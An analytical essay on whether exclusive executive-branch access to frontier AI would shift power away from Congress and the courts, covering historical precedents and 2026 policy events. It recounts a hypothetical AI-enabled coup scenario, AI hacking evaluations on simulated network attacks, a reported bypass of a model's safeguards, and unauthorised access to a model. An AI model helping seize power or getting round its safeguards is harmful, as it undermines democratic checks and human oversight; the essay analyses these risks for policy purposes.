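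Oleszek finds an even longer delay in the adoption of the voting machine. Thomas Edison patented an electric vote recorder in 1869 and demonstrated it in Washington. A committee chairman told him that members did not want a quick count, because slow roll calls helped the minority hold up bills. The House rejected the idea in 1870, by 86 votes to 82, and did not begin voting electronically until 1973.

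These cases support continuity, but they are weak evidence about exclusive access. Congress could have used television in the 1950s but didn't because its members did not agree that cameras would do them more good than harm. Rozenshtein's claim about AI concerns a different limit, the labor that communication requires. Even with television, a president needed people to write each message, and one speech had to serve the whole country. Rozenshtein argues that a government could use AI to produce personalized messages for every citizen at almost no extra cost. That would significantly change presidential communication, but it would not depend on keeping the technology from Congress.

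### Three computers on Capitol Hill

The computer is a closer precedent for AI than the bomb or television, because the same machine can do many kinds of work. In June 1966 President Johnson sent his department heads a memo praising computers for helping to launch satellites, run Social Security, collect taxes and advance medical research. The federal government had 2,600 computers and spent $2 billion a year on computing, according to Langbart's National Archives blog post *Computers in the U.S. Government*.

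The following year there were three computers on Capitol Hill, according to House Historian figures that Publius Forum's *Photo* reprints from the newspaper Roll Call. The Senate sergeant-at-arms, the clerk of the House and the Library of Congress's research office, the Legislative Reference Service, had one each. Congress used them for inventory, payroll and other accounting.

The ratio of nearly 900 to one overstates the gap, because Congress did not pay pensions or track satellites and so had far less to compute. It matters more that none of Congress's three machines helped members judge a policy. One member in the mid-1960s approved of this, saying it would be "a sorry day for the country when Congressmen have been replaced by computers".

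The political scientist Kenneth Janda thought Congress badly needed information systems. Janda (1965), in *Information Systems for Congress*, cites interviews with a random sample of 80 House members in 1963. When asked what kept them from doing their jobs, 78 percent mentioned the complexity of decisions or a lack of information, which was the most common complaint. The executive supplied much of the information that members did have, including information about its own proposals.

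Janda went through government surveys of research on information processing from 1957 to 1964 and found that executive agencies, mostly the armed services, were paying for dozens of projects. He found two under legislative authority, and Congress had paid for neither. Of the 287 suggestions for reforming Congress that a joint committee collected in 1965, only three concerned information systems, even on a generous count.

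Janda doubted that agencies would let Congress use the executive's systems instead. His evidence was that in 1960 Defense Department officials told Senate staff that they did not want the Library of Congress to store the department's scientific documents. Much of the material was secret, but the officials also gave a more political reason. Anything the Library held could reach congressional committees, and the executive was withholding some of the material from them. By 1961 the Defense Department was also developing a computer system to search documents by subject and rank them by relevance.

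In the 1970s, the Treasury Department had a computer model that estimated how much revenue a change in the income tax would bring in. The staff of Congress's joint tax committee had to ask the Treasury to run the model for them, so the Treasury's staff often knew what the committee was going to raise before the two sides met to argue about the tax law. Frank Ryan, a mathematician who directed the House's computer office from 1971 to 1976, called this a flagrant violation of the distance that ought to separate a committee from an agency. By the time he described the problem in *Computers in the Legislature* (Ryan, 1977), the committee could run a Treasury-designed model on the House's own computers without revealing its questions.

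Computers could help Congress compete with the Treasury, but Ryan had less success with a system for scheduling committee meetings. To work well, it needed each committee to report which of its rooms were free. Chairmen feared that other committees would then ask to use them, so Ryan's office left the rooms out, and he worried that nobody would use the system.

### How Congress hired its own experts

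Computers were only part of what members felt they lacked. George Miller chaired the House science committee in the early 1960s, when it had to judge the plan to land a man on the moon. He complained that his members were not scientists and had to "take a great deal on faith". In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett pointed out that committees got their expert advice from the same scientists who had thought up a program and would spend the money. Even the president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, told a House subcommittee that the executive's work had outgrown Congress's ability to deal with it, according to Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*

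Senator Edward Kennedy compared the analytical staff of the two branches at a hearing published as *Office of Technology Assessment for the Congress* (Senate Committee on Rules and Administration, 1972). He said that two executive agencies had recently studied research on civil aviation with a budget of $1 million, more than fifty professional staff and outside contractors. The office that Congress was considering would not be much larger than that team, though it would have to cover every technology.

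Congress responded with three changes in four years. In 1970 it turned the Legislative Reference Service into the Congressional Research Service and told it to do more policy analysis. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study the effects of new technologies. The encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment* dates the third change, the creation of the Congressional Budget Office, to 1974. That office gave Congress its own estimates of budget costs, so members no longer had to rely on the president's.

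Members wanted the Office of Technology Assessment for its independence at least as much as for its expertise. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, told the House that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". But the original bill let the president appoint four of the board's eleven members, and Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, expected three others to side with the president. He persuaded the House to fill the board with members of Congress instead, and the final board had six from each chamber. Kunkle thinks the bill would have failed without this emphasis on serving Congress against the executive.

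The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did its first study because drug companies and administration experts had given a Senate subcommittee contradictory testimony about generic drugs, and the senators needed someone else to tell them who was right. OTA also worked on defense, and in 1984 it opposed the Reagan administration's position on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The administration accused OTA of exposing defense secrets, but the charge did not hold up.

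A Republican Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) on September 29, 1995 (FedTech, 2013). OTA's opponents wanted to save money and thought the Congressional Research Service could take over many of its duties. The office had drawn criticism for years. According to a Los Angeles Times article (1989), its reports were comprehensive but not insightful, and little happened after the press covered them. No president took OTA away from Congress, so Congress was partly responsible when later members lacked technical advice.

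### Has any earlier technology been both broad and exclusive?

Computers were useful across most of government, but the executive had no monopoly on them. Banks and universities had them in the 1960s, and Congress could buy its own once it decided to. The executive did have a monopoly on nuclear weapons and reconnaissance satellites within the American government, but these had few uses. No technology in this history was clearly both useful across most of government and exclusive to the executive.

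A few earlier cases partly resemble exclusive executive access to frontier AI. The National Security Agency's computers were general-purpose machines working in secret. Congress could have bought a computer, but it lacked the intercepted messages and the programs for searching them. The Defense Department's collection of scientific documents covered many fields, and officials deliberately kept it from a library that served Congress, but someone still had to read the documents and decide what they meant. Before the House got its own computers, the tax committee depended on a tool that only the executive could run, though that tool only estimated revenue.

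The best precedent for general-purpose cognitive labor may be the federal bureaucracy rather than any machine. Mosher was complaining about the executive's thousands of experts, who worked for the president and could plan a program, estimate its cost and write the testimony defending it. But the president never had exclusive use of their expertise. Congressional committees recruited staff from the agencies, and experts sometimes told Congress things the White House did not want it to hear. Around 1970, some of Nixon's science advisers opposed his antimissile system and his supersonic airliner before Congress. According to Kunkle, Nixon abolished their committee in January 1973 because he saw their opposition as insubordination. The advisers could still give Congress the same advice as private citizens.

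If the president alone had a frontier model, he could have the breadth of this expertise without having to share it. The argument from continuity is weakest here. Congress has caught up with the executive before by getting the same kind of help, first its own analysts and then its own computers. It needed its own computer to deal with the Treasury on equal terms, so needing its own AI model would not by itself be new. Being unable to get one would be new, and congressional staff would have to send their questions to the officials they were trying to check, as the tax committee's staff once did.

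## Is general-purpose cognitive labor a broader advantage than a secret sensor or weapon?

The Treasury's computer model helped the executive in one kind of dispute with Congress, over how much a tax change would raise. A reconnaissance satellite has about as narrow a use. It can show whether a launch site exists, but few disputes between a president and Congress have depended on a question like that. People who think frontier AI is different from these tools start from the range of work that a single model can do.

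Much of the three branches' dealings with each other is office work, and a capable enough model could help with nearly all of it. The Justice Department writes briefs, and judges and their clerks read them. The president's budget office and the Congressional Budget Office publish rival estimates. Committee staff search records for what officials left out of their testimony, and agency lawyers look for leeway in the statutes that members draft. Congress and the executive branch also have to explain themselves to the public.

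Congress and the courts could use the same AI models in their own constitutional work. Congress could write laws just as well without satellite photographs of Soviet airfields, but a model could help it draft bills, estimate costs and question officials. If a model does those things well, a legislature without one does its job less well than it could, even if the president never uses the model against Congress.

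In many of these tasks, success depends on doing better than the other side. A judge, for example, compares a legal brief with the opposing one. If both sides used a model to improve their briefs, the result might stay the same, but if only one side had the model, that side might win a case it would otherwise have lost. By contrast, the president learns the same thing from a picture of an airfield whether or not a senator has a copy.

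The executive also has more information for a model to analyze. In 1960 the CIA's missile analysts could not get through the material the government had already collected. Today, according to Rozenshtein, 20 people using Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI program for analyzing video, can do work that used to take 2,000. A committee with the same software could not do that work because it would not have the video.

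### Exclusive access as a political advantage

Davidson and colleagues make the boldest case for a broader advantage. They assume AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as political strategy, persuasion and hacking. This was far beyond any system when they wrote in April 2025. They estimate that by 2030 a company could run millions or even billions of copies of such AI around the clock. They think a small group would still struggle to take over a country if everyone could use the AI, because others could keep the group in check.

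A head of state with exclusive access to frontier AI could ask for help with almost every part of a power struggle. Davidson and colleagues mention winning elections, forming alliances, spreading targeted disinformation and dismantling checks and balances while keeping plausible deniability. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a head of state moves all frontier AI development into a new agency on national-security grounds and keeps the best systems for himself. His party wins landslides with tailored messages. He selectively sues opponents, stages a cyberattack that people blame on a foreign power, and uses it to invoke emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature, and nobody can mount serious opposition.

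In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes Venezuela's slide into authoritarian rule, which happened without AI, as a long struggle in which the would-be autocrat even spent time in jail. He thinks powerful AI would give such a leader a big strategic advantage if the leader could deny it to opponents. The advantage would come from the range of tasks AI can do, since the same system could advise on the court case, the election campaign and the negotiations with a wavering ally.

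Davidson and colleagues recommend substantial government oversight of AI that develops weapons, similar to what Congress set up for the atomic bomb. For AI that does general-purpose intellectual labor and strategy, they want developers to share the capability itself, ideally with the public. If that is too dangerous, they would still share it with many people in both the executive and the legislature, and with auditors and oversight bodies. Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy needed clearances and good advice to oversee the bomb, but they did not need to have the weapon themselves. The recommendation to share strategic AI implies that clearances and briefings would not be enough for its overseers. This is close to claiming a difference in kind, though it assumes that AI will be much better than human experts.

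### Why the executive may gain more from the same model

O'Keefe and colleagues call AI, as companies now develop it, "a centralizing technology". The largest source of wealth today is human capital, meaning people's skills and knowledge, which no institution can easily control centrally. Data centers and model parameters are easier to control, and the institutions that control them and direct them toward their own ends will benefit most. The executive is better placed to do this than Congress, which the paper describes as "a 'they' not an 'it'". If Congress got the model, it would go to 535 members with different goals, many of them in the president's party.

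This argument does not depend on exclusive access, but it affects what sharing AI with the other branches could achieve. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress and especially the courts may need to get useful AI tools sooner than they otherwise would, just to maintain the present balance of power. They also ask whether AI could strengthen those branches. Judges have often deferred to agencies because the agencies had the experts. The Supreme Court weakened this practice in 2024, and judges would have even less reason to defer if AI gave them comparable expertise. AI might also help members of Congress negotiate and draft a bill quickly when an agency abuses its power.

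Three of Rozenshtein's mechanisms for expanding presidential power concern emergencies, law enforcement and persuasion. Exclusive access matters to them in different degrees.

Rozenshtein argues that foreign attackers could use AI to attack power grids and banks so persistently that the emergency never ends, and American courts usually defer to the president in an emergency. This scenario requires other countries to have capable AI, so it could happen even if the president had no monopoly. Exclusive access matters when somebody has to judge the threat. Rozenshtein warns that the president's own AI systems might soon help decide what counts as an emergency. A committee with no comparable system could struggle to dispute that judgment, as Senator Symington struggled to dispute the missile estimates without the photographs.

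What Rozenshtein calls perfect enforcement hardly needs exclusive access to AI. Congress has written many harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would have time only for serious cases. Rozenshtein imagines an AI system that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and automatically starts a case against each of them. The total punishment would be far greater than Congress intended, yet the president could say that he was only carrying out the law. He would need government databases and the legal power to enforce. A congressional committee with an identical model could not use it to stop any of the cases. Congress would have to change the law, probably over the president's veto.

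Mass persuasion falls in between. The Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech, and Rozenshtein finds no limit in the case law on the amount of that speech. In his scenario for 2027, the White House responds to a scandal by flooding social media. A parent in Ohio who worries about safety sees claims that the congressional investigation threatens police funding, while her neighbor, a law student, sees posts about partisan witch hunts. Exclusive access would matter here only if a better model made the messages more persuasive and Congress had no way to match them.

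### A committee subpoenas records

A dispute over documents shows how exclusive access could matter in routine work. Suppose a House committee subpoenas 12,000 records about a failed program, and the agency that ran it resists. The numbers in this example are invented. For each record, the agency must either hand it over or write a legal claim explaining why it is withholding it. The committee can contest each claim with a written answer.

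Suppose the agency has ten lawyers on the matter and the committee has three. Each works 40 hours a week for 25 weeks, after which the Congress ends and the subpoena lapses. A claim or an answer takes a lawyer two hours, or twelve minutes for whichever side has the model.

| Who has the model | Claims the agency writes | Records it hands over | Claims the committee answers | Claims left unanswered |
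|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 5,000 | 7,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Only the agency | 12,000 | 0 | 1,500 | 10,500 |
| Both sides | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 | 0 |

Without the model, the agency has to choose which records to protect, and the committee gets more than half of them without a dispute. If only the agency has the model, it can claim a reason to withhold every record, and the committee can contest only one claim in eight. If both sides have it, the committee can answer every claim, but it still gets no records until a judge rules on the claims. If the judge could decide 500 claims by the deadline, the agency would still be withholding most of the records after it, even if its claims were weak, so the judge would also need help to work faster.

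The results depend heavily on how much time the model saves. If it only halves the work for both sides, the agency can write 10,000 claims and the committee can answer 3,000. That leaves 7,000 unanswered, twice as many as without the model. The agency has more lawyers, so the same speedup adds more claims than answers until the agency runs out of records to withhold. With these numbers, the model has to make lawyers nearly six times as fast before fewer claims go unanswered than if neither side had it. Equal access can therefore still favor the executive, as O'Keefe and colleagues expect.

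Owning a satellite would not change the numbers in the table, because the agency's lawyers would still need two hours for each claim even if it owned a hundred of them. If the records were about satellites, classification would give the agency a stronger reason to withhold them, but that advantage would come from the secrecy rules rather than the satellites' ability to take pictures.

The example also assumes that the model's work is good enough to use. The agency's lawyers save much less time if they have to check every claim carefully, and a judge may lose patience with an agency that files thousands of bad claims.

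### What did tests reported in 2026 find?

Persuasion is one of the areas where models have done best. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader who might be a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

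AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Some of the debaters then practiced against the AI that had beaten them, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

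The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from how much information it could deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Groups of persuaders who made more factual claims changed opinions more, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. The agency in the subpoena example wins in a similar way, by using its model to produce more than the other side can answer.

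Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The researchers had also paid people to chat with a stranger, for a median of 14 minutes. A White House would find it hard to get most voters to do that. It might gain even less with members of Congress, who usually know the people trying to persuade them.

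Hackenburg and colleagues warn that whoever has the best access to persuasive AI could gain influence, but add that cheap, widely available AI could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. They also worry that when both sides of a dispute have the best models, the companies that supply them could decide which positions the models will argue for. In that case, the president and Congress could have equal access but both depend on the same company.

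Hacking is closer to the old secret weapons than persuasion is, but one branch of government could also use it against another. The CIA's search of a Senate committee's network showed that an agency under investigation may want to see its overseers' files. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a 32-step attack to take over a simulated corporate network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

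By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview could finish the attack in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first attack in three of ten attempts.

These simulated networks were easy targets because the models started with access to the network, faced no human defenders and were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The tests show a large gain in a valuable skill, but the model might still be unable to break into a congressional committee's computers.

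Models have done worse when they had to decide for themselves what was worth doing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* because many forecasts assume that AI will soon speed up AI research. They took the main research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 for model use and more for computing. One or two of each paper's authors then reviewed what the agent wrote.

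The agents handled all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired their computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a six-point scale. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the project. Both agents used less than half of their model budget. When the team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, they again found underpowered experiments and no original contribution.

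Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. Still, the agents failed at something that matters in a congressional investigation, where investigators have to decide which records could settle a question and notice when a line of inquiry is unproductive. Opus 4.8 would have given an agency or committee a lot of technical help, but a person would still have had to run the investigation.

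Congress has had even worse results with a simpler task. The Congressional Research Service tested six AI models over two years on about 1,000 bills to try to clear a backlog of bill summaries, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI*. The service's director, Karen Donfried, told the House Administration Committee that less than 3 percent of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. She asked for $1.6 million a year for better models and five data scientists and developers. The service wants a model that can handle confidential information and that it might be able to train on legislative data.

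Summarizing a bill seems like an easy task for general-purpose cognitive labor, so this result is a serious problem for the claim that current models help with nearly everything. But FedScoop does not name the six models, and some were probably well behind the frontier because the trial lasted two years. The service also has higher standards than many users. Congressional offices already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and one congresswoman submitted an amendment summary that included the words "Claude responded".

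The Congressional Research Service had access to the models it tested but got very little acceptable work from them. An executive agency with more engineers and a larger budget might have done better with the same models, which would give the executive an advantage even without exclusive access.

Older models' failures are weaker evidence about newer models than their successes are. If AI models in use in 2025 could out-persuade champion debaters, newer ones probably can too, but newer models may no longer make the mistakes that older ones made in summarizing bills. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat their experiments with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Until someone publishes similar results for newer models, the evidence supports a broad advantage in producing text, code and arguments quickly, but an advantage in deciding what to do with them remains doubtful.

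### Authority, money and votes

The argument from breadth may overrate analysis. Branches of government get most of their power from legal authority, money and votes, and a better model does not give one branch another's legal powers. In the subpoena example, the agency could refuse to hand over any records without writing any claims. The committee could then write an excellent report on why the refusal was illegal, but the House would need a majority to hold an official in contempt, and a criminal prosecution would depend on the president's Justice Department. Congress can also cut an agency's budget for bad reasons or no stated reason, if it has the votes.

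Rozenshtein accepts part of this objection. He wants Congress to rebuild its technical expertise, but he warns that members and judges could understand AI and still defer to the president. Congress has given up expertise before, when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment. Access to a frontier model will not make members confront a president of their own party if they do not want to.

The reply is that a branch needs analysis to use its authority well. A member of Congress who has to vote on contempt wants to know whether the missing records matter, and someone has to work that out. Even the power of the purse takes a lot of analysis. Congress can forbid an agency to spend money on a program, but the agency's lawyers may find another account that the ban does not cover. With a capable model, they could search the whole budget for one, and committee staff without such a model might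 not notice until the money was spent. The same need led Congress to create its own budget office in the 1970s.

The side with better analysis can also gain power through delay. The agency in the example only has to keep the dispute over its 12,000 claims going until the subpoena lapses, even if it persuades no one that the claims are right.

The objection is strongest for decisions that Congress can make simply by voting. If the Senate rejects a nominee or Congress refuses to fund a program, the president loses even with a better model. The reply is stronger when a check requires a lot of work by a deadline, as in a lawsuit or an investigation. There, exclusive access to a frontier model could weaken Congress and the courts in a way that a satellite never could. Giving them the same model would help, but the subpoena example suggests that they might also need more staff and time.

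If AI became as capable as Davidson and colleagues assume, a president whose model was much better than any human strategist could use it to win elections and the support of wavering members of Congress. The tests reported in 2026 show nothing close to that. They show that models can win an argument with a stranger, but members of Congress also answer to constituents, donors and party leaders.

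## How exclusive is the executive's access, and how long does it last?

The CIA and the Air Force paid for CORONA, and the government was its only customer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build frontier AI models mostly with private money and sell access to them, so a congressional committee can often buy the same model that an agency uses. This is the main objection to worrying about exclusive access. In the subpoena example, the agency gained most when it alone had the model, but a company that wants revenue has good reason to sell to the committee too.

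A company can also decide not to sell, and a government can influence that decision. Officials might get a model before other customers, get a version with fewer restrictions, or press the company to withhold the model from others. American officials did all three to some extent in 2026. As far as the public record shows, their advantage usually lasted weeks, and they never had a frontier model that nobody outside the government had.

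### Decades for satellites, months for models

The executive's lead in satellite photography lasted around 25 years, and its own satellites kept improving in the meantime. CORONA returned its first pictures in August 1960, but its first cameras could show only objects about 40 feet across or larger. The French satellite SPOT 1 offered slightly sharper pictures to paying customers from 1986. By the early 1990s Russia was selling images about as good as those from CORONA's last camera, which first flew in 1967. The American company Space Imaging launched IKONOS, the first commercial satellite to take one-metre pictures, in September 1999. That was 39 years after CORONA's first pictures, but the gap overstates the lead because IKONOS took much sharper pictures than the first CORONA cameras.

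The US government could still control access to satellite pictures after companies began selling them. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, it bought exclusive rights to the IKONOS satellite's pictures of the country, so newspapers could not buy them to check the Pentagon's account of the bombing.

AI companies have caught up with each other much faster. Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, 2026. By May 5, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) was describing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as equally capable. The British government's hacking tests roughly support this. GPT-5.5 did as well on the simulated network attack as the first version of Mythos Preview, although a newer version of Mythos Preview had by then done better.

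Open-weight models take somewhat longer to catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, an open-weight model. According to Quartz (2026), it came close to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which were only weeks old, and beat both on at least one independent benchmark. *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, still placed it behind the leading American models.

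Once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody can take back the copies, so the executive can't regain exclusive access to that level of ability. A congressional committee could run such a model on its own computers without showing its questions to an agency or a company, as the tax committee once did with the Treasury's revenue model. The people who guard congressional networks might decide against allowing a Chinese model.

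These lags may be a poor guide to a model that the executive kept for itself. A secret model might stay ahead for longer than a public one, because rivals couldn't train their own models on its answers to copy some of its abilities. American officials accuse Moonshot and other Chinese companies of this practice, called distillation, though it is unclear how much it contributed to Kimi K3. Chinese developers are also short of chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years.

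OpenAI had its own chips and researchers, and it matched Mythos within a month even though Anthropic had given the model to only a few dozen organizations. To keep a long lead over others in the United States, a president would have to hold back every leading American developer at once, or take over their work, as Aschenbrenner expects. With the industry as it was in 2026, a lead of a few months was more realistic, and its value would depend on how quickly the executive could use it.

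### What the June 2026 order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, two months after Mythos alarmed officials. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave several departments 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The tests include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials.

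A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners", whom the two choose together. Participation is voluntary, and another clause bars reading this part of the order as authority for a mandatory license or permit.

The 30 days are the government's head start over the trusted partners. Everyone else may wait longer, because the partners come first and the order sets no date for a public release. The order does not mention Congress or the courts. Officials are supposed to help agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals and community banks get better cyber defense tools, including covered models where appropriate, but the list leaves out the Senate, which also has networks to defend. The order does not forbid developers from giving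 Congress a model early, and Congress can buy whatever the public can buy.

A model becomes covered by the order because it is good at hacking, but the government then gets access to the whole model, including its ability to draft a brief or plan a campaign. The order leaves open what officials may do with the model, but it allows restrictions on use and disclosure, so a developer could insist that officials only test it. A month of testing would do little for an agency's lawyers, but if they could use the model in their work, a month would be long enough to prepare for a hearing.

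According to Fortune (2026), the departments worked out a more detailed framework, which the White House showed to selected companies on August 4 but decided not to publish. People briefed on it told Axios that it covers closed-source models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national-security risk, but that it does not clearly define either condition (*Scoop*, 2026). It exempts open-weight models. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials said they might change this exemption.

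Officials also asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, according to a second Fortune report (2026). The government would then see a nearly finished product before launch, but after the developer's own staff had used it. In September, sources told Axios for another *Scoop* (2026) that it was still unclear who has access to the submitted models or reviews them. So the public can't tell whether a submitted model stays with a few testers or could reach the president's staff.

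### How the White House influenced access

Before the order, the White House had already begun to influence who could use new models. By late April 2026, about 50 companies and organizations had access to Mythos, and Anthropic wanted to add about 70 more. An administration official confirmed that the White House opposed the plan (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026, *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*). Officials were worried about security, with some reason, because a small group in a private online forum had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

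Some officials also feared that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve more customers without hampering the government's own use of Mythos, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. People who use the same model compete for the same computers, which gives an agency a practical reason to want fewer users. Showing a satellite photograph to a senator does not create this problem, because the photograph stays just as useful when more people see it.

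Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific legal authority to block a model's release and no defined threshold for doing so. The White House's leverage was its ability to worsen an already bad relationship with the company.

The executive also had trouble organizing its own access, and many civilian agencies had little or none. In April, when agencies asked whether they could use Mythos, the president's budget office said it was looking into it, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Two months later, agency technology leaders still lacked clear direction from the White House on how to get access, as Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*.

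On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos but meant for general use. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by cutting off all its customers.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government seemed to be reacting to a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, known software flaws, and it claimed that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too. This is Anthropic's own account of the dispute, and the company had a lot of money at stake. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter.

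*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers regained access to Fable 5 on July 1. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 approved organizations. DW reported that the administration had not said how it would vet them.

In this episode, the government showed that it could take a model away from hundreds of millions of people on a Friday evening. This is sometimes treated as proof that the president can keep a model for himself, but Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, and its statement made no exception for government customers. The directive also did not apply to American citizens, so Anthropic could have kept serving members of Congress if it had been able to separate Americans from its other users. To gain exclusive access, the government would also need a way to keep the model running for its own agencies and a legal ground for excluding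 Americans.

OpenAI limited the release of its next model without such an order. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government, and said the government had asked for this. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called it "bad news". By July 8, less than two weeks later, the administration had approved a broad launch, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress.

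In mid-July, CNBC reported that a new program called Gold Eagle would require companies to get Washington's approval before giving any partner early access to a model. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the members of their own early-access programs, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, describes this as a shift of power from the companies to the government.

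A White House official denied CNBC's report, telling reporters that the administration does not approve private releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". CNBC relied on unnamed sources, so the denial deserves some weight. But the two accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because a company that has just watched the government shut down a competitor's product might agree to a great deal without being ordered to.

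Critics on the left and the right both describe this arrangement as licensing. The Center for American Progress calls it "de facto licensing". *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "a licensing system in disguise" and compares it unfavorably with the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Congress set up a drug approval process that rests on technical grounds and gives companies due process, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private.

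The Center for American Progress also worries about elections. It argues that without public rules, an administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and exclude the Democratic National Committee. This is a more practical version of Cowen's question about the rival candidate. The example is hypothetical, and the organization concedes that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate.

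Londoño also claims that other branches have no mechanism for questioning the White House's decisions, which seems too strong. Several senators had written to the administration about the framework by August. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would set terms on which the government could suspend a dangerous model. Congress could also amend the statute that authorizes export controls. It had so far made very little use of its means to intervene.

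On October 4, 2026, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's strategy on AI, which his administration had begun to call "super intelligence". The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, heads the force. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. None of the four leaders Trump named comes from Congress or the courts.

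According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, the group has 120 days to make recommendations to the president, which makes them due around February 1, 2027. At its first meeting, it formed committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. None of these committees is devoted to access for the other branches.

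### Secret models and unrestricted versions

Evidence shows that the government often gets an unrestricted version of a model that the public can use or soon will, rather than a secret model. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with breaking into a power company, and add filters that catch some of what gets through. If a developer removes these safeguards for one customer, that customer can get answers that others can't, although the model may have no more knowledge than the public version.

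The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, because testers would learn little about the abilities of a model that refuses to answer. Staff from other parts of the government can take part, and CAISI's agreements allow testing on classified systems.

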